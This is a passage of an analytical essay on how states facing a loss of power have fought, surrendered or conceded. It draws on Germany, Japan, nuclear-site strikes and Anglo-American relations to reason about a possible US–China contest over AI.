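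A failed preventive attack can also leave the attacker with a more hostile enemy. A target that never intended the harm the attacker feared will probably dismiss the attacker's stated reasons as an excuse and conclude that the attacking regime will always want war. By one count, governments have stuck to a demand for unconditional surrender despite heavy losses in only four interstate wars since 1816: the Paraguayan War, the Iran–Iraq War, and the European and Pacific parts of the Second World War. Fear of decline helped to start all four. If a state that was behind in AI bombed its rival's data centres in the mistaken belief that the rival was determined to subjugate it, the attack might make the rival determined to do so.

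Some losers fight to delay the loss. Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020), in *Stall Wars*, point out that a state often keeps part of what it is fighting over until the war ends. Suppose a ruler holds 80% of some territory and could either settle and keep 30% for good, or fight and hold the 80% for two more years before losing everything. If the damage from fighting is ignored and the ruler values each year at 70% of the year before, settling is worth 1.0 and fighting 1.36. At 90%, settling is worth 3.0 and fighting only 1.52. An ageing dictator, or one who expects a coup, may therefore choose a hopeless war that a more secure ruler would avoid. In the paper's model, war becomes more likely when the more patient state is powerful but holds the smaller share during the dispute.

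### What peace would do to the leader

Powell's point that rulers' interests can diverge from their country's also applies to ending a war. George Downs and David Rocke developed the best-known version of this argument in 1994. Citizens cannot easily tell whether their leader had good reasons for going to war, so they judge by results and remove leaders who lose. This discourages reckless wars. But once a war is going badly, a leader who would otherwise lose office has a strong reason to continue, because even a small chance of victory offers a chance of staying in office. This is usually called gambling for resurrection.

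In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans argues that a losing leader's temptation to fight on depends on the type of regime. A companion article, *Fighting for Survival* (2000), sorts regimes into democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, and sorts leaders' fates into staying in power, losing it, and losing it and being exiled, imprisoned or killed. Mixed regimes, which he also calls semi-repressive, contain several competing groups and exclude much of the population from power. Only their leaders are likely to suffer the worst fate whether the defeat is moderate or disastrous.

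Suppose, again with invented numbers, that staying in office is worth 1 to a leader, leaving it safely is worth 0, and exile, prison or death is worth −1. Fighting on ends either in victory, which keeps the leader in office, or in disaster, which brings exile, prison or death. A democratic leader who would leave office safely after a modest defeat should fight on only if the chance of victory is above 50%. A dictator who would stay in office after a modest defeat has no reason to fight on. The leader of a mixed regime gets −1 from either a modest defeat or a disaster, and so should fight on if there is any chance of victory.

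Goemans finds that wars with a losing mixed regime last longer than other wars and kill more soldiers on both sides. Later evidence gives less support to the idea that mixed regimes are distinctive. In 77 interstate wars since 1816, after allowing for terrain, strategy and relative power, losing mixed regimes held out about as long as full autocracies. The clearer difference was that more democratic losers settled sooner and after fewer deaths. Leaders also know less about their own futures than the theory assumes, and soldiers, legislators and rivals can take the decision about whether to keep fighting away from them.

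The incentive itself is probably the more durable part of the theory. In 2010 Debs and Goemans replaced the three regime types with two questions: how much does a dispute's outcome affect a leader's hold on office, and how badly does the leader fare after losing office? Leaders with little to fear on both counts should make concessions more readily. Democratic leaders mostly fit this description, and Debs and Goemans found that differences among non-democratic regimes also predicted which ones went to war.

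Sarah Croco argues that leaders who took their country into a war, or who have close political ties to those who did, expect punishment for losing it and therefore hold out for a better result. A successor without such ties can blame the previous government and make peace. In civil wars between 1980 and 2010, leaders who bore responsibility for the war were also less willing to end it or make concessions, and their wars more often ended in an extreme result. Still, peace doesn't require a change of leader. Of 103 leaders in office at the start of a war that their side lost, 82 were still in office when it ended, so fear of punishment must often delay a settlement without preventing it.

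A psychological explanation leads to similar predictions. In experiments that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 80% of participants preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000, but 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. According to their prospect theory, people tend to avoid risk when they see themselves as gaining and to accept it when they see themselves as losing. Leaders in decline might gamble for that reason alone. The theory is difficult to apply to states, however, because its predictions depend on what a leader counts as normal. It predicts that a leader who has already got used to a loss will stop gambling to recover it. Students choosing between imaginary sums are also in a very different position from officials debating a war. And a leader who expects to die after any defeat would have reason to gamble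 without any psychological bias.

### Germany, 1917–18

By the end of 1916, Germany's leaders saw little prospect of winning on land. Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff calculated that if submarines could sink merchant ships without warning, they would destroy 600,000 tons of shipping a month and force Britain to make peace within five months. This would probably bring the United States into the war, but he expected Britain to give in before American troops could matter. Kaiser Wilhelm II approved the plan in January 1917, and the United States declared war in April. Sinkings passed the target that month but then fell as Britain began sailing merchant ships in convoys, and Germany now faced another great power.

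Russia's collapse gave Germany a second opportunity to seek peace in the west. Once the eastern war ended in March 1918, Berlin could have offered to restore Belgium in return for a settlement. But many German leaders wanted lasting control of Belgium because they did not trust Britain and France to leave it alone if it were neutral. General Erich Ludendorff, who ran the army with Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg and had great influence over the government, instead launched a series of offensives to win the war before the Americans arrived in strength. Prince Max of Baden later recalled asking Ludendorff what would happen if they failed, and Ludendorff replied that Germany would then have to perish. The offensives gained more ground than any attack in the west since 1914, but Germany lost hundreds of thousands of men it could not replace.

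Defeats in battle then changed the high command's mind, as Slantchev's theory would predict. The Allies counter-attacked in July and broke through at Amiens on 8 August, where thousands of Germans surrendered. On 29 September, as Bulgaria left the war, Hindenburg and Ludendorff told the government it must ask for an armistice at once. Civilian politicians who had heard optimistic reports for months were stunned. Ludendorff also wanted the parliamentary parties brought into government so that they would bear responsibility for making peace. Prince Max, who had not led the country into the war, became chancellor and wrote to President Woodrow Wilson. This is close to the change of leadership that Croco's theory would predict, although the leaders who had lost the war arranged it themselves.

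The terms soon threatened the rulers. On 23 October Wilson wrote that if he had to deal with Germany's "military masters", he would demand surrender rather than negotiate. Ludendorff now wanted to fight on, and the Kaiser dismissed him. Meanwhile the naval command, without telling the chancellor, ordered the fleet to sea for a last battle against a much larger British force. The admirals wanted to save the navy's honour and its claim to a future after the war. Sailors off Wilhelmshaven were unwilling to die for these aims and refused to sail at the end of October. The mutiny spread to Kiel and then across the country, and the Kaiser lost his throne on 9 November. The armistice followed two days later.

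Germany is one of Goemans's main cases, and the high command's behaviour fits his theory well. It took larger risks as its prospects worsened, and a modest peace would have exposed it to angry demands for reform from a population that had suffered for years with little say in the war. But the case does not clearly favour his explanation over the others. Holtzendorff's figures gave the government a reason to hope, and the generals' distrust of a neutral Belgium was probably sincere. The leaders were also punished unevenly. Wilhelm died in exile in 1941, but Ludendorff fled to Sweden and soon came home, and voters elected Hindenburg president in 1925.

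Theories about national leaders tend to miss that a military may try to fight on after its government has decided to stop. The German navy's order nearly started a major battle after the government had made that decision, but the crews prevented it by refusing to carry out the order.

### Japan, 1945

By the summer of 1945, Japan had lost most of its navy, American bombers had burned many of its cities, and a blockade was cutting off food and fuel. The six men on the Supreme Council for the Direction of the War had to agree on any plan to end the war. None of them expected to defeat the United States, but the army's leaders hoped to make an invasion of Kyushu so bloody that Washington would offer better terms. This strategy makes sense in Slantchev's framework, where a state that expects to lose can still gain by persuading its enemy that victory will bring heavy losses.

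The council also hoped that the Soviet Union, which was still neutral in the Pacific war, would mediate a peace. In July Emperor Hirohito wanted to send Prince Fumimaro Konoe to Moscow to ask for this help. Stalin had promised his allies in February that he would attack Japan, and he stalled by giving the Japanese no clear answer. As long as mediation seemed possible, the council could put off a decision that might have split it.

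On 26 July the Allies issued the Potsdam Declaration, which called for the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces and did not mention the emperor. The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on 6 August, and the Soviet Union declared war two days later. On 9 August, as Soviet troops advanced into Manchuria, the United States dropped a second atomic bomb, this time on Nagasaki. The council still split evenly. Three members would accept the declaration if the imperial house survived. The other three also wanted Japan to disarm its own forces, try its own war criminals and avoid or limit a foreign occupation.

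Hirohito broke the deadlock in the early hours of 10 August, and Japan offered to surrender provided that this did not harm his powers as sovereign. The American reply placed the emperor's authority under the Allied commander and left Japan's eventual form of government to its people, without saying whether he would keep his throne. The council split again, and Hirohito intervened a second time on 14 August. That night, army officers seized the palace grounds and searched for the recording of his surrender speech. Senior commanders refused to join them, the coup collapsed, and the speech aired on the radio the next day.

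Historians disagree about whether the Soviet attack or the atomic bomb did more to bring about Japan's surrender. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa emphasises the Soviet attack, which ended the hope of mediation and opened a new front. Sadao Asada gives more weight to the bomb, which let the peace party argue that science rather than the army had failed. The two events came so close together that the dispute may never be settled. Both changed what Japan's leaders believed about the future, but the council remained divided until the emperor settled the argument.

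Preserving Hirohito's position was the one surrender term that everyone in the council supported, and surrender became possible once he was willing to trust an ambiguous Allied answer about it. The evidence is mixed on whether an explicit guarantee in July would have ended the war sooner. Japan's ambassador in Moscow urged his government that month to accept surrender if the imperial house could survive, and the foreign minister refused. A guarantee would probably have strengthened the peace party, but before August the army still believed that one more battle could win much better terms. The emperor's safety seems to have been necessary for peace but not sufficient. Hirohito remained emperor until his death in 1989, although the occupation stripped him of political power.

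### A shift in power without battles

These cases apply only partly to AI, and most of what follows is inference. The largest difference is that AI could overturn the balance of power in peacetime. Ludendorff learned from the defeat at Amiens that his army was failing. The government of a trailing state might have only intelligence reports, AI test scores and the claims of its rival's companies. None of this shows directly who would win a war, and officials could interpret it to suit their hopes or budgets for years. The two sides' beliefs about who would win, which would converge after a few months of fighting, might therefore never converge in peacetime.

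The leading state could try to supply the missing evidence by demonstrating what its AI can do. It would have good reason to, because uncertainty generally helps the weak and hurts the strong in Slantchev's model. A strong state has to accept losses to prove its strength, while a weak one receives better offers than it otherwise would. But demonstrating a cyber weapon often helps the victim fix the weakness it exploits, and an impressive display might frighten the trailing state into acting sooner. The trailing state, by contrast, might get better terms if its rival thought it was only slightly behind, so it would have reason to resist inspections and to avoid opening talks if that could look like weakness.

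The absence of battles might also make acceptance easier. The public knows when a war was lost and who was in charge, but a country can fall behind in AI without a visible moment of defeat. A government that controls its press could call the result a success or avoid the subject. On Croco's logic, accepting defeat would be most dangerous for leaders who had publicly staked their reputations on winning. In 2017 China's government announced a goal of making the country a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and American officials have made even bolder promises about dominance. A successor could abandon such goals more easily than the leader who set them.

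Rulers may fear losing power well before they fear losing territory. A state with much better AI could expose corruption among a rival's officials, break its censorship, impersonate its commanders or help conspirators to organise. Rulers can give up a province and stay in office, but they have no similar partial concession to make when their own survival is at stake. Even an agreement meant to reassure them could threaten their hold on power. Saddam Hussein seems to have believed before 2003 that inspections thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would also help them to undermine his regime. A government that let foreign monitors into its data centres, or ran its ministries on its rival's models, might have the same worry.

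In Debs and Goemans's terms, AI-enabled subversion would make leaders who concede more likely to lose office, and would put them in more danger if they did. More rulers would then behave like the mixed-regime leader in the example above, for whom settling is as bad as losing disastrously. The Japanese case suggests that a believable assurance about the ruler's own future could matter more than generous terms on anything else, though what the leading state could credibly promise today is a separate problem.

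Automation could remove a check that worked in 1918, when the German fleet stayed in port because thousands of sailors refused to sail. Japan's coup likewise failed largely because senior commanders would not join it. If machines crewed the ships and software ran the cyber units, a desperate ruler, or a small group of officers acting without permission, would need far fewer people to obey. Giving AI control of weapons to keep up with a stronger rival might therefore make a last gamble easier to carry out, even if the AI never malfunctioned.

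### Parties, dictators and elected leaders

No state has yet had to accept a decisive AI disadvantage, so evidence about how different regimes behave in war is only a rough guide to how they would respond to one.

A strong party-state should be fairly able to accept a moderate loss, if Goemans is right about repressive regimes. It controls the news, watches potential opponents closely and can replace a failed leader without giving up power. In 1979 China withdrew from Vietnam after about a month of fighting with heavy losses and declared victory. If a rival's AI lead reduced Beijing's influence abroad, the party might respond in a similar way. It would be less willing to accept a loss if it thought that its rival could use AI to bring it down. China's leaders have studied the fall of the Soviet Communist Party as a warning, and they would probably take great risks to counter such a threat.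 Xi Jinping's long tenure also makes it harder to blame a failure on somebody else. China today therefore has some features of a party-state and some of personal rule, and it isn't obvious which would matter more in a crisis.

Personalist rulers, whose regimes depend on one individual, face the worst prospects if they lose office. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 rebels killed him after a NATO air campaign had helped them defeat his forces. North Korean officials have often cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons. Such rulers also tend to promote officers for loyalty and punish bad news, so they may learn late that they have fallen behind. Few colleagues can overrule them, which adds to the danger that they will fight on. They could still settle quickly if they trusted an offer of safety, because they need fewer people's consent.

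Elected leaders normally retire comfortably after leaving office. They also tend to receive franker military advice, and regular elections let the country replace whoever is to blame. On this evidence, an American president facing a Chinese lead in AI would have less personal reason to gamble than most autocrats in the same position. Presidents have also been less likely to start foreign conflicts as elections approach. But the evidence comes mainly from disputes that left democracy intact. If voters believed that a foreign power was about to gain permanent control over their politics, they might demand resistance and punish compromise, much as Americans rallied behind a long war after Pearl Harbor. A president would also be less sure of a safe retirement if the leading state could manipulate the courts and elections that normally provide it.

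## When have states facing a loss of power attacked?

Unlike leaders in a losing war, who have to decide when to stop, a trailing state at peace would have to start the fighting itself, against a rival that might never have attacked. Great powers have started such wars before, most famously Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. In recent decades Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites to keep weaker enemies from getting the bomb. Fear of a future loss of power played a part in all of these attacks, but it is rarely the only cause. Levy writes in *Preventive War* that he can think of no war that this fear would have been enough to cause on its own.

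### Germany in 1914

German leaders feared Russia, which had more than twice Germany's population and was using French loans to enlarge its army and build railways towards the German border. Russia expected to finish this programme in about 1917. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia could bring its armies forward, so each new Russian railway made the plan less likely to work. Levy explains that the generals were confident they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might not be able to beat Russia and France together.

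In July 1914, a shift in power from Germany to Russia seemed close to certain. On 6 July, eight days after a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told his secretary, Kurt Riezler, that the future belonged to Russia, "which grows and grows". He had much less evidence of what Russia would do with its strength. The historian Stephen Schuker objects that German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. The political scientist Robert Jervis still thinks their fears were reasonable. Governments can count a rival's battalions and railways more easily than they can predict its intentions, and its data centres would also be easier to count.

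In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argues that major wars usually begin when a militarily strong state expects a deep decline that it cannot stop by peaceful means. Germany is one of his leading examples. The danger is greatest when the state has a stronger army than its rival but a smaller population and less economic potential, because its decline then looks permanent. Copeland also expects more danger when there are only two great powers. Levy's explanation is that a declining state then has fewer possible allies and less reason to worry that heavy losses in a war will leave it exposed to a third power. For both reasons, a contest between the United States and China looks more dangerous than Europe did in 1914.

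Copeland and the historian Marc Trachtenberg debate the German case in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). They agree that fear of decline drove German policy and that mobilisation timetables did not force the politicians into war, but they disagree about what Germany wanted. Copeland explains the two positions by ranking five possible outcomes from Germany's point of view.

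| Rank | Copeland's view | Trachtenberg's view, as Copeland describes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continental war with allies | Local war in the Balkans |
| 2 | Local war in the Balkans | Negotiated peace |
| 3 | Negotiated peace | No change |
| 4 | No change | Continental war with allies |
| 5 | Continental war without allies | Continental war without allies |

If Copeland is right, no offer over Serbia would have satisfied Berlin, because Russia would have kept growing stronger. If Germany instead wanted a smaller war and risked a larger one to get it, a better offer or a clearer warning might have made a difference.

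Copeland points first to the winter of 1912–13, when Austria-Hungary and Russia both mobilised over a Balkan war and Berlin told Vienna to hold back. Germany was still building up its army and finishing work on the Kiel Canal, and Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg told the Austrians that using force would be a grave error when conditions might improve. In July 1914 Germany was ready, and it urged Austria-Hungary to be firm with Serbia. Copeland also finds it telling that Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, weeks before it planned to fight there. The declaration had no military use, but it ended any chance of a settlement between Vienna and St Petersburg. When the army's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, heard that day that Britain might keep France neutral, he complained that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well.

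Trachtenberg answers that Germany was reacting to Russia's own preparations for war, and that some French and Russian leaders also thought it better to fight soon. He adds that refusing to compromise does not prove that a state wants war, since states in a crisis often wait for the other side to give way. Copeland replies that France and Russia preferred an early war only because they had concluded that Germany was about to start one, and that they otherwise had every reason to wait until 1917.

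Copeland makes the stronger case in that exchange, though some of his documents are weaker evidence than they appear. Historians have questioned whether Riezler later rewrote his diary entries for July 1914, and Moltke may have been speaking sarcastically because his plan had just collapsed. The safer conclusion seems to be that fear of decline made Germany much more willing to risk a general war, not that Berlin would have refused any peace.

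Other historians put more weight on ambition. Fritz Fischer, whose work set off the modern debate, argued that Germany's wartime aims had guided its policy all along. According to *Russian War Guilt* in the Claremont Review of Books, these aims included reparations, pushing Russia back towards Asia and colonising eastern Europe. Fear and ambition are hard to separate, because conquest can also stop a rival from growing. Scholars now have a similar debate about why Russia invaded Ukraine. The political scientist Barry Posen believes that Moscow attacked because it expected Ukraine to grow stronger and closer to NATO, according to *Russia's 2022 Ukraine invasion was a preventive war, not imperial expansion* in India's World.

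Trachtenberg finds that the German army neither counted on a short war nor felt very confident of winning, and Moltke believed the fighting would ruin European civilisation for decades. Germany achieved its main aim when Russia collapsed in 1917, but it still lost the war. Its war plan had sent the army through Belgium into France, which brought in Britain, and its submarine attacks later brought in the United States. Trachtenberg thinks Britain would probably have stayed out if Germany had invaded neither country. A state falling behind in AI could make the same mistake of drawing in other countries if it attacked chip factories outside its rival's territory. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of war.

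### Japan in 1941

Japan's leaders could estimate when and by how much their power would decline. They had been trying to conquer China since 1937, and in July 1941 they occupied southern French Indochina, within reach of the oil of the Dutch East Indies. The United States froze Japan's assets, and American oil exports to Japan soon stopped. According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), Japan imported 90% of its oil, at least three-quarters of it from the United States, and had enough in storage for 18 to 24 months of normal use, though a large campaign would use it up sooner. Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, reports that Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that the fleet could fight for a year and a half and might not win in that time.

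The naval balance was also about to shift against Japan. Congress had voted in 1940 to enlarge the American fleet by 70%. In late 1941 Japan had 70% of America's naval tonnage, and its planners expected the ratio to fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. They were broadly right about the trend. By Record's figures, the United States built 8,812 naval vessels during the war and Japan built 589.

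Japan could have peace, but only on terms its leaders thought intolerable. The United States would restore trade if Japan left its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdrew from Indochina and China. Japan's leaders suspected that the Americans would demand Manchuria next, and perhaps Korea. Even if they did not, Japan would still depend on a hostile government for its fuel. In August Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe proposed a personal meeting with President Franklin Roosevelt. The Americans wanted to settle the main issues first, and Morton writes that this strengthened the Japanese army leaders' belief that the United States would never give way.

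Japan's leaders did not plan to conquer the United States. They planned to seize the oil, fortify the islands of the western Pacific and make retaking them so bloody that the Americans would settle. In a paper for the imperial conference of 6 September 1941, officials admitted that Japan could hardly expect the United States to surrender, but hoped that American opinion might change after Japanese successes or a British defeat. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who conceived the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe in 1940 that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow.

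The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Record quotes, rejects the common view that this was madness. He finds "a prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives". The formula for preventive war from earlier in this account supports him up to a point. If the trailing state's rival offers it no concessions, the condition for attacking shrinks to

q(p − s) > c,

where q is the chance that the attack works, p what the state would then have, s the value of submitting and c the damage from war. Suppose that Japan's leaders saw a one-in-five chance of exhausting the Americans, valued the resulting settlement at 0.6 and valued submission at −0.4. War would then be worth fighting if it cost less than 0.2, even though Japan would probably lose.

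However, the formula understates how much a state loses when its attack fails. About three million Japanese died in the war, and Japan lost Korea, Taiwan and Manchuria as well as China. The United States occupied Japan after it surrendered in 1945. Nagano had argued in September 1941 that Japan faced ruin either way and should choose to fight. That belief did more than optimism about winning to make war look reasonable.

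Jeffrey Taliaferro explains the same decision through prospect theory, and Levy also treats Japan as a good example of gambling to avoid a loss. The president of the emperor's Privy Council, Yoshimichi Hara, warned that giving in would throw away the gains of wars going back to the 1890s. He treated the whole empire as the status quo, including recent conquests that Japan had not yet secured. Sagan's explanation, based on calculation, and Taliaferro's, based on psychology, are hard to tell apart here, because a government that hates losing territory will also put a very low value on submission.

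The way Japan made decisions also made war more likely. Between April and December 1941, senior ministers and officers held 56 conferences bearing on the war, yet the army never seriously assessed the United States as an enemy. It considered a Pacific war the navy's business and would not object unless the navy declared outright that it could not win. Morton writes that the two services also compromised over strategy. The navy wanted to advance through the Philippines and the army through Malaya, so they agreed to attack both at once. Japanese leaders also hardly considered whether Roosevelt could have persuaded Congress to fight if they had attacked only British and Dutch colonies.

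American officials misjudged Japan just as badly. Roosevelt planned to tighten the restrictions gradually, because he expected a complete oil embargo to provoke an attack on the Dutch East Indies. Officials who favoured a harder line refused every export licence, and Roosevelt let the resulting embargo stand. One of them, Dean Acheson, believed that "no rational Japanese" could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. His reasoning left out the consequences of staying at peace, which the Japanese were also considering.

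American controls on chip exports to China resemble the oil embargo on Japan, but they are much less severe. China keeps the chips it already has and can make others, whereas Japan was burning through its oil reserves. But if Beijing thought that computing power over the next year or two would decide which country dominated the other, an embargo on chips might give it a deadline to act, as the oil embargo did for Tokyo.

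Germany and Japan also had plans for a fast opening campaign. One theory of power shifts holds that having such a plan determines whether a declining state fights or bargains, because a government that foresees only slow attrition has less reason to hurry. If so, a new way to cripple data centres in a single night could raise the risk of war even if the balance of AI capability did not change.

### Strikes on nuclear programmes

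Attacks on nuclear sites are the recent attacks most like a strike on an AI project, because the attacker tries to stop a weapon from being built. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, would otherwise have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust. The threat was less certain than he suggested. Fuhrmann points out in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that international safeguards covered the reactor and should have made it difficult to use for weapons. Israel didn't trust the inspections enough to rely on them.

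The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not retaliate against Israel, which faced little more than condemnation at the United Nations. It is less clear whether the attack worked, because an attack can delay a nuclear programme but also make it harder to find later. The raid destroyed Iraq's most important nuclear facility, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has found that it also prompted Saddam to begin a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb. When the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991, it missed some because it did not know they existed.

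In 2007 Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor that was not yet operating, and Syria bulldozed the remains. As Fuhrmann explains, Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility, so one successful raid could cause a long delay. Iran had spread its work over about half a dozen sites and had built one of them, Fordow, inside a mountain.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, bombing nuclear and military sites and killing senior commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, partly with bunker-busting bombs. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and launched a limited attack on an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed on 24 June. The strikes heavily damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international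 inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again eight months later, on 28 February 2026. This war extended well beyond nuclear sites, and its opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that hosted American forces, and it disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Fuhrmann had listed closure of the strait among the consequences that might deter an attack on Iran, but the risk of closure did not prevent this one.

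The Iranian case suggests that a trailing state may not be able to strike once and then return to peace. The attackers had destroyed buildings and killed experts, but Iran still had knowledge and material, and it now had a stronger motive to rebuild. A government might conclude that it has to attack repeatedly or bring down the regime. AI programmes may be even easier to rebuild, since developers can store copies of a model's weights elsewhere.

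Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons, so their attackers could expect missiles, terrorism or higher oil prices, but not the destruction of their own cities. China and the United States could each destroy the other's cities. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either of them going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless, and training an AI model would often look harmless. The one partial exception in the record came during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, the centre of Israel's nuclear programme, although Israel already had the bomb. The missiles missed, and Iraq was already at war with Israel's ally, the United States, so the attack is weak evidence of what a government would risk in peacetime.

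These attacks count against the idea that democracies don't fight preventively, since Israel and the United States both elect their leaders. According to Fuhrmann, every state without nuclear weapons whose nuclear sites came under attack was undemocratic, partly because outsiders trust secretive autocracies less. If that pattern holds, an American government falling behind China might be more tempted to strike than a Chinese government falling behind the United States.

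### What larger samples show

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not reliably deter attackers. States were more likely to attack, or consider it, if they believed that a nuclear-armed opponent might use the bomb or become more aggressive.

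A history of violent conflict between the two states was one of the stronger predictors of an attack. In the version that Fuhrmann and Kreps published in 2010, its coefficient is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, and another team reproduced this result from the original data and code in 2020. The coefficient is almost three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, but it is imprecise because attacks are so rare. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8. The United States and China have not fought each other since the Korean War, so they would probably score lower on this measure than Israel and Iraq did.

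None of the targets could retaliate with nuclear weapons of its own, so the study's finding about retaliation is based on fairly bearable levels of harm. It is not evidence that a government would ignore the threat of nuclear retaliation.

Studies of war in general disagree about whether fear of decline makes war more likely. Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, measured a preventive motive and found that it was common when states fought but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, instead used a statistical model of each state's future power to approximate what leaders at the time might have expected. They found that when one state's expected chance of winning a future war against another rose, the other became more likely to start a war against it.

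Bell and Johnson's approach is closer to the theory, in which leaders act on forecasts. A successful attack also prevents the feared power shift, so a study that looks only at shifts that took place will miss such cases. Iraq, for example, never got the bomb that Begin feared. But a statistical forecast is only a substitute for what leaders believed, and the standard data on national power are crude. Levy observes that they miss sudden jumps from a new railway, a large arms sale or a technical breakthrough. Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian railway helped provoke Japan's attack in 1904, and Czech arms sales to Egypt in 1955 alarmed Israel before the Suez war.

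A breakthrough in AI would be another such jump in power. It would be even more unusual if its effects came through the economy. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large and rapid economic shifts in power as exceedingly rare. Two centuries of data therefore contain few cases comparable to an AI breakthrough.

### The cases that are easy to miss

In one count of 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997, about 29% were preventive or pre-emptive. The count leaves out states that expected to lose power but stayed at peace, so it can't show how likely a declining state is to attack. Suppose a hundred states expect a steep loss of power and ten of them attack, while twenty other wars break out for unrelated reasons. Fear of decline would be behind a third of the wars, but only one in ten of the states that feared decline would have attacked.

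Famous cases skew the evidence towards states that attacked. Germany and Japan left archives, trial records and a large body of scholarship, while a government that noticed its decline and did nothing may have left only a few pessimistic memos. Fuhrmann and Kreps reduce this problem by including attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out. But they can count only those that left evidence, and some countries open their archives much more readily than others. Their count of near misses would also exclude a government that never thought of attacking.

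Selection effects can also make shifts in power look safer than they are. A rising state that expects an attack may slow down or make concessions, so the most provocative shifts never happen. Someone who saw only the peaceful cases might wrongly conclude that the leading state could push ahead without risk. Anyone estimating how often decline leads to war has to include shifts that passed quietly, such as Britain's acceptance of American growth, and ask why they did.

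## When have states accepted a loss of power?

Some states have accepted a loss of power, but to very different degrees. Britain made a series of concessions to the growing United States rather than respond as Germany did to the growth of Russia. The Soviet Union did not attack while only the United States had the atomic bomb, but Stalin conceded almost nothing and raced to catch up. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China as each built its own bomb. Mikhail Gorbachev gave up the Soviet position in Europe with almost no use of force.

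### Britain and the United States around 1900

The American economy outgrew Britain's in the early 1870s, and by 1900 the United States made about 24% of the world's manufactured goods, compared with less than 19% for Britain. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, thought it was too late to stop America's rise by war. He wrote in 1902 that Britain might have cut the United States down to a manageable size by intervening in the American Civil War, but that "two such chances are not given to a nation".

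Britain's concessions to the United States began in 1895, when President Grover Cleveland insisted that Britain submit its border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration and hinted at war if it refused. Britain agreed, and in 1899 the arbitrators gave it most of the disputed land, but it had conceded that Washington could intervene in a quarrel between Britain and a South American state. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to an equal say over any canal across Central America and let the United States build and fortify one alone. In 1903 a British judge sided with the Americans over the Alaskan border, which infuriated Canada. Britain then closed or reduced its naval bases in Canada and the Caribbean.

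A war with the United States would have gone badly for Britain. Britain could not defend Canada's long land border, it bought much of its wheat from the United States, and it needed its fleet to watch France, Russia and later Germany. From 1899 to 1902 it also had a large army fighting in South Africa. Lord Selborne, who ran the Admiralty, warned in 1901 that the Americans could build a bigger navy than Britain's if they chose to pay for it.

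Political scientists disagree about whether these calculations were enough. Christopher Layne argues that Britain gave way over Venezuela because it was strategically overstretched. The German threat cannot explain this first concession, since Germany passed its first big naval law only in 1898, but Britain was already worried about France and Russia. John Owen counters that many people in each country saw the other as a fellow liberal state and did not want to fight it. American dominance also looked bearable, because the United States had a small army, was an ocean away and showed no interest in ruling Britain or most of its empire. Many people in both countries believed in an "Anglo-Saxon" racial kinship, which made the other side's growth less alarming, and no comparable belief links the United States and China.

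Britain's choice eventually left it exposed to American pressure. When Britain invaded Egypt in 1956 to regain control of the Suez Canal, the United States withheld financial help until Britain agreed to leave. By then the gap in power was so wide that Britain had to obey, but it remained safe and self-governing. A trailing state that expected to be treated this well would have little reason to risk a war.

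### The Soviet Union without the bomb, 1945–49

Stalin expected much worse from the Americans, and his country lost power almost overnight, although he had received warnings. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch of the American bomb and the planned date of its first test. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of David Holloway's history of the Soviet project, the secret police chief Lavrentii Beria suspected that such reports were a trick to make Moscow waste money. The bombing of Hiroshima ended the doubt, and two weeks later Stalin ordered a crash programme and put Beria in charge of it.

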